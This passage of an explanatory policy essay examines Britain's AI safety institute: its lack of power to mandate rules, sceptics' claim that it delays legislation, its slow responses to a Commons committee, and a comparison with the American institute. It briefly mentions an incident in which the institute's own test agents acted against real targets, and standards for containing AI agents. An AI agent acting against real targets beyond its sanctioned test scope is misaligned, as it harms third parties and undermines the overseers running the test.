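That sentence is disappointing to someone who wants regulation, because the government's own experts thought that practice was falling behind the technology but proposed to fix this by cooperating with the companies concerned. However, a civil service body could hardly have written anything else. The institute has no power to mandate anything, and its staff cannot publicly demand a law that ministers have not agreed to, so the statement is poor evidence of what they said in private.

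The timing may also have encouraged caution. The day before the statement, the Telegraph had reported that the White House would let American companies share early models with the institute again. Demanding compulsory controls at that point would have been awkward. On the day of the statement, Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", so ministers made the threat of legislation themselves and left the institute to talk to engineers.

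Best practice can have some influence on developers without a law. If the institute published a clear standard for containing AI agents during training, for instance, an insurer or a government buyer could ask whether a developer met it. Parliament could later make it a legal duty. But until then, a developer that ignored the standard would lose only its reputation and perhaps some customers.

### Does expertise without power help to avoid regulation?

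Sceptics worry that the institute makes it easier for ministers to do nothing. When asked about frontier AI, ministers can point to a respected body of experts, which sounds like oversight even though the experts cannot stop a company from releasing a model. On this view, the recruits have lent their credibility to a policy of not regulating.

Ministers' answers to Parliament offer some support for this. As Labour's promised bill became less likely, they described the institute's job as building evidence and left rules to existing regulators. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer who wanted AI principles in law quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The peer argued that Britain already knew what to do and had the legislative experience to do it. If so, spending more years gathering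 evidence would mostly delay legislation.

Companies also speak to ministers directly. Their chief executives met Sunak at Downing Street before the Taskforce had a chair, and two of them spoke to Burnham the day before the institute's letter was dated. Anthropic has hired people who know British government well, including Matt Clifford. The institute has a couple of hundred staff and is competing for ministers' attention with some of the most valuable companies in the world.

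In November 2026, though, Burnham told Byrne that some people in the laboratories had said that "intervention is needed", and that even they were becoming worried. The institute was telling him much the same thing, which makes its influence harder to separate from theirs. A prime minister might still want his own experts, because a chief executive who warns about dangerous AI may be sincere and may also want rules that suit his company. Burnham could compare what Amodei and Hassabis told him with the view of officials who had tested the companies' models and had nothing to sell.

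The main reply to the sceptics is that the government could not have regulated well in 2023, when DSIT had one frontier AI researcher. The government now has people who can draft a technical standard, judge a company's safety claims and run a difficult test within days of receiving a model. The business committee, which wants much stronger laws, made a similar point in its November report, saying the government could not manage AI safety without assembling the right skills. The committee wanted to protect the institute's access to both talent and models. Any future testing law would need such a team, and building one after a disaster would take years.

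This reply is convincing about what the institute makes possible, but it cannot justify inaction indefinitely, because lack of knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. Ministers said in November 2023 that they needed to understand the risks before they wrote rules. Three years later their own experts were telling them that control of AI might not keep up with its capabilities. Within about a week of the letter, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, ruled out a testing law for Britain alone because Britain might lose access to foreign models, a risk that more testing would not remove.

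It is hard to show that the institute caused the delay in legislating. Ministers had chosen a light approach to AI before they created the Taskforce, and they had economic and diplomatic reasons to keep to it. Without the institute, Britain might have legislated sooner, but it might just as easily have had neither a law nor staff to test AI models.

### Answering to Parliament

Because the institute has this much access to ministers, it also has to explain itself to MPs, and in 2026 one committee thought it was doing so badly. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

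Byrne wrote that the request was "not a trivial" one, because the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the future of work. He told de Zoete that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave, asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

The institute took almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. It had some excuse, because that summer it changed directors, lost the department it belonged to and dealt with the incident in which its own test agents acted against real targets. The reorganisation had also made it less clear who should scrutinise the institute. Byrne's committee examines the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but responsibility for the institute had passed to the Cabinet Office. Even so, these events do not explain such a long delay.

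The complaint reflects a weakness in the institute's position. Its staff are civil servants, so ministers answer for them in Parliament, and MPs who want the institute's view usually have to ask a minister. In September Onwurah asked the government, not the institute, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The answer depends on both technical and political judgement, and MPs could not easily tell the two apart.

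Burnham did better on 30 November, when he published the institute's letter on the same day he quoted it. That evening Downing Street published his own letter on AI, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). MPs could therefore read the institute's advice for themselves, but this was the Prime Minister's choice, and he could have kept a less convenient letter private.

### The American comparison

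The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time as Britain, and comparing the two helps to show what protected the British one. Both hired respected researchers, and Paul Christiano, who had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, joined the American institute in 2024. Both depended on companies' cooperation, and neither had a law of its own to protect it.

The British and American institutes fared differently when governments changed. Labour kept Hogarth, Ilott and the research team. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office, and in June his administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. Both institutes had technical skill and lacked legal protection, so neither factor explains the difference. It probably came from the attitudes of the incoming governments,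 since Labour had campaigned for firmer rules on AI, while Trump's administration distrusted the idea of AI safety.

The American body continued to test models with its British counterpart, and by 2026 the US government had become more interested in the subject. The Star reported in May that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, which were similar in some ways to the British approach. In its October statement, the British institute listed a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a fellow technical authority. This is probably the American body under a third name.

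Cavanaugh and Camilleri say ten other countries have set up organisations like the institute, often with British help. They think the institute can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

That independence has a drawback, because most of the leading developers are American. The British institute kept its leaders and reputation through a change of government, but it still lost early access to new models for at least 17 days because of a request from the US government.
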